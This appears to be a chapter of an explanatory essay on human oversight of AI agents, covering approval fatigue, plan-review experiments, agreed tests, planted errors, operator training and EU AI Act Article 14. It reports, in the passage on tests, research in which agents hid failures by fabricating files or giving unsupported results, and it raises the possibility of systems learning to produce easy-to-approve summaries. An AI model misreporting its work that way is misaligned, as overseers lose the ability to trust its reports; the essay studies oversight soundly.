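Asking the user for approval largely addresses Norman's complaint that machines give too little feedback. The assistant stops, shows what it is about to do, and waits, so the user doesn't have to take over a task that is still running. This is a good way to handle a few high-stakes steps that nobody can reverse, such as paying an invoice or deleting the only copy of a file.

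The weakness of asking for approval is that most requests are harmless, and people learn to approve them without reading, as most of Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done. If there were fewer requests, users could check each one more carefully. If an agent takes 200 actions and asks about all of them, a user who spends five seconds on each needs about 17 minutes. If only three of the actions are irreversible and the agent asks only about those, the user could spend a minute on each and finish in three minutes.

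Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect several ways to reduce the number of approval requests. A company can set fixed limits on what an agent may do without permission, and use automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement. The agent can finish a logical unit of work and show the related changes together. For important steps, it can offer several options, so the user has to choose one instead of just clicking "yes".

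An assistant can also ask less often by having the user approve a plan before the work starts. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether forcing functions make people better at reviewing such plans. In July and August 2025, 214 people reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, along with a draft based on each plan. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

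Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were. One group then only clicked "Proceed". A second group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a third had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a fourth did both. Everyone then rated the work again and described any problems.

People who had to identify assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question, but no group differed significantly from the one that clicked "Proceed". The paper's abstract says that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is true only in comparison with the what-if question. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so here too their preferences did not reliably predict what worked.

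Ghosh and colleagues also report a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks. In this analysis, the assumptions question cut the odds of a correct judgement by more than half, compared with no question. However, the order of the four groups is the exact reverse of that in the raw results. The analysis also implies that people judged faulty plans more accurately than sound ones, when the raw results show the opposite. Correct and incorrect answers may have been swapped in the analysis. If so, the assumptions question more than doubled the odds of a correct judgement. Until someone checks this, the trial is weak evidence either way. Everyone in it used AI, so it also can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes by writing the texts themselves.

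### Agreed tests and actions that can be undone

An assistant can also do a whole task alone if the user has decided beforehand how to judge the result. Suppose an agent converts 5,000 invoices to a new format. The number of invoices and the total for each customer must match the originals, which the agent can't alter. If either check fails, the user throws away the new files and starts again. Nobody has to watch the agent, so it matters much less that people don't watch reliable machines closely.

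The tests can miss problems that nobody anticipated, and participants in "Looks Fine to Me" failed to fix most of the defects that their automatic checks didn't cover. Being able to undo the work doesn't help if nobody finds the defect, and it helps little if someone finds it only after customers have paid the wrong amount.

When an AI agent writes code, who writes the tests probably matters. A programmer who plans tests for a billing system has to think about refunds, as they would when writing the code. They keep some of the understanding that supervisors tend to lose, while the agent still does most of the work. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it may omit refunds from both.

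The tests also need to rely on evidence the agent can't produce itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach, or fabricating files. A test that only counts the references in a report would accept invented ones, so a better test would look up each reference in a library catalogue.

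In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to conclude that people overseeing an agent need to know its abilities and limits, see enough of what it does, have real control over it, and step in before a small problem becomes serious. Testing the finished work gives people little chance to step in early, so it is a poor way to oversee tasks that can cause harm before they are finished.

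An assistant can combine the designs. For example, it could draft a hundred customer emails on its own, run tests on the names and amounts, and ask for approval once before sending them. The user would write the few emails that need tact.

### Practice, training and planted errors

With any of these designs, the user still has to expect errors and know what they look like. Giving the task back to the user for a while can help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using a flight simulation like the one in the 1992 complacency experiment, where a computer watched the gauges. For the first 40 minutes, all groups caught few of the computer's failures. Midway through the second of three half-hour sessions, one group had to watch the gauges by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been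 monitoring poorly had to do so. Both groups caught significantly more of the computer's failures after it took over again.

This is encouraging, because it took only ten minutes, but it isn't clear why it worked. People may have regained a feel for the gauges, or learned how often faults occur from having to deal with every fault themselves. The change of routine may also have made them more alert, as a telephone call did in Mackworth's clock test. Testing a group that spent the ten minutes on another task would help to separate these explanations.

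A programmer could copy the remedy by writing one function in ten by hand. If writing a function takes 30 minutes and checking the agent's version takes 12, ten functions would take 138 minutes, instead of 120 if the agent wrote them all. Nobody knows whether one in ten is enough, or whether the benefit seen in a 90-minute experiment would last for months.

Another remedy is to let people see the machine fail during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail. For half the students, it also failed to report two of the ten faults during training. In the test that followed, the aid failed to report two more faults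 and then gave one wrong diagnosis.

| | Only warned | Also saw failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The percentages imply only about ten people in each group, but the difference at the first fault is very large. A warning alone did little good. The warned group then seems to have learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training, but learning that way is too late in work where the first failure can kill someone.

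The training did not make participants less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. About 74% followed it, in almost equal numbers from each group. This is near the top of the 20% to 75% range in the earlier studies described in *Misuse of automation* by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey. One in five of the people who followed the diagnosis had looked at all the readings that proved it wrong. Those who rejected it had already been more thorough on earlier faults, checking 89% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

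An earlier study from the same laboratory had the opposite result. After students saw wrong diagnoses in training, they checked diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch more closely for unreported faults. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed rather than the whole machine. These results suggest that training can at least reduce some kinds of complacency if it includes the relevant failures, although *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. Training for users of an AI assistant should therefore include several kinds of failure, such as an invented reference, an omitted requirement and a program that passes its tests but is wrong.

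The students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment all practised finding faults by hand on the first day, but they all worked with the aid in the test. Parasuraman and colleagues gave the gauges back to people for only ten minutes. Both experiments therefore show how to improve supervision, but not whether it becomes as good as doing the task.

Airports routinely use planted errors. Software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener notices, and gives immediate feedback. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added an item to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who found more of the fictional items also did better in covert tests, where people tried to smuggle real prohibited items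 through security. On average, screeners passed 79% of the covert tests.

Planted items are therefore a useful way to measure detection. The study doesn't show that planted items improve detection, because no screeners worked without them. Screeners found a growing share of the fictional items over the four years, but the screeners may have learned to recognise the images. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

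Planted errors would give the user of an AI assistant an estimate of their own catch rate, which most users lack. But at the airport's rate of 2.9%, a user would have to review about 3,450 changes, or more than 11 reports like the one in the editing example, to meet 100 planted errors. If they caught half, their true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 60%.

The assistant would also have to remove every planted error the user missed, or the test would leave errors in the report. Airport screeners have to examine the bag again once the fictional item disappears. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may then assume the bag is safe, and a user who has just found a planted error could relax in the same way.

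### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than its user can read, so the user approves work quickly, thinks about it less, and then loses the skill and awareness needed to notice mistakes. If the developer treats these approvals as evidence of good work and trains the next version on them, the system learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which gives users even less reason to look closely.

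There is good evidence that people approve things without reading them, but weaker evidence that their abilities suffer a lasting decline. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on people's own accounts, including a blog post and a Reddit post, and on early evidence that people who write essays with AI have less connected brain activity. Much of their evidence also concerns people who use AI to avoid thinking, and a person who checks every line critically may keep their skills quite well. The fall in colonoscopy results after doctors began to use AI fits the argument but has other possible causes. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues have not observed it and present it only as a possibility.

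They propose six kinds of remedy:

- making users think before they approve something
- choosing carefully which decisions need approval
- measuring how well people oversee
- training people and having them practise without AI
- scheduling breaks and rotating staff
- giving the job to qualified people who don't benefit from approving the work

Most of these ideas come from earlier research, and researchers have tested a few of them, though rarely with AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues mark two proposals as new, which are to track whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, and whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires. Nobody has tested either proposal or the full combination of measures, even though Mitchell and colleagues argue that no single measure is enough.

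Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers has its own problems. Employers could use the data to judge staff, and people tend to satisfy a measure without doing what it is meant to track. A reviewer whose employer records the time spent on each page can leave the page open without reading it, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, which is harder. The experiments suggest a more exact answer, which is that people will probably adapt to errors they discover and stay careless about the rest. The students who had only been warned adapted after a single failure, probably because the consequences showed them that something was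 wrong. People can't learn from a silent defect until somebody finds it, which may be why experience with agents made no measurable difference in "Looks Fine to Me".

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools will be enough, but they point out that an explanation is useful only to someone who still has the attention to read it. Software also can't give a tired reviewer a break or stop a manager from rewarding speed. This seems right, although a tool that shortens a check from a minute to five seconds could help more than most training.

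The strongest objection is that better models will need less checking. Mitchell and colleagues reply that perfect agents are unrealistic and that current laws and safety policies require oversight now. But an agent doesn't have to be perfect. By the break-even calculation, delegating is better for a user who would make far more errors than the agent, even if the user catches none of the agent's errors. Checking would then be worthwhile only for errors that are very harmful or very quick to find. However, people also give better models longer and riskier tasks, so the harm from the remaining errors may not fall.

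Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, goes further and argues against human oversight of AI that supports decisions. He says people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the AI's advice least when it would help them most. People who know this about themselves should commit in advance to accepting the advice, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. That could be sensible for kinds of cases where the AI has been shown to be more accurate than the people it advises, but it would be reckless for a new kind of case, because nobody would be left to notice if the AI handled it badly.

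### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two qualified people must in most cases separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

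Article 14 does not set a catch rate or a way to measure one. This is a serious gap because, as the students who had only been warned showed, awareness does not guarantee performance. A company that wants its oversight to work, not just satisfy the wording, should plant errors and count how many its reviewers find.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI for sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring credit and deciding who gets public benefits, as well as many uses in policing and border control. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, also counts. An ordinary writing or coding assistant usually doesn't. The Act also exempts some systems in the listed fields if they pose no significant risk and don't profile people, including systems that only improve work a person has already completed. That exemption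 gives companies a legal reason to consider letting the person work first.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), the change took effect on 27 July, and Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.
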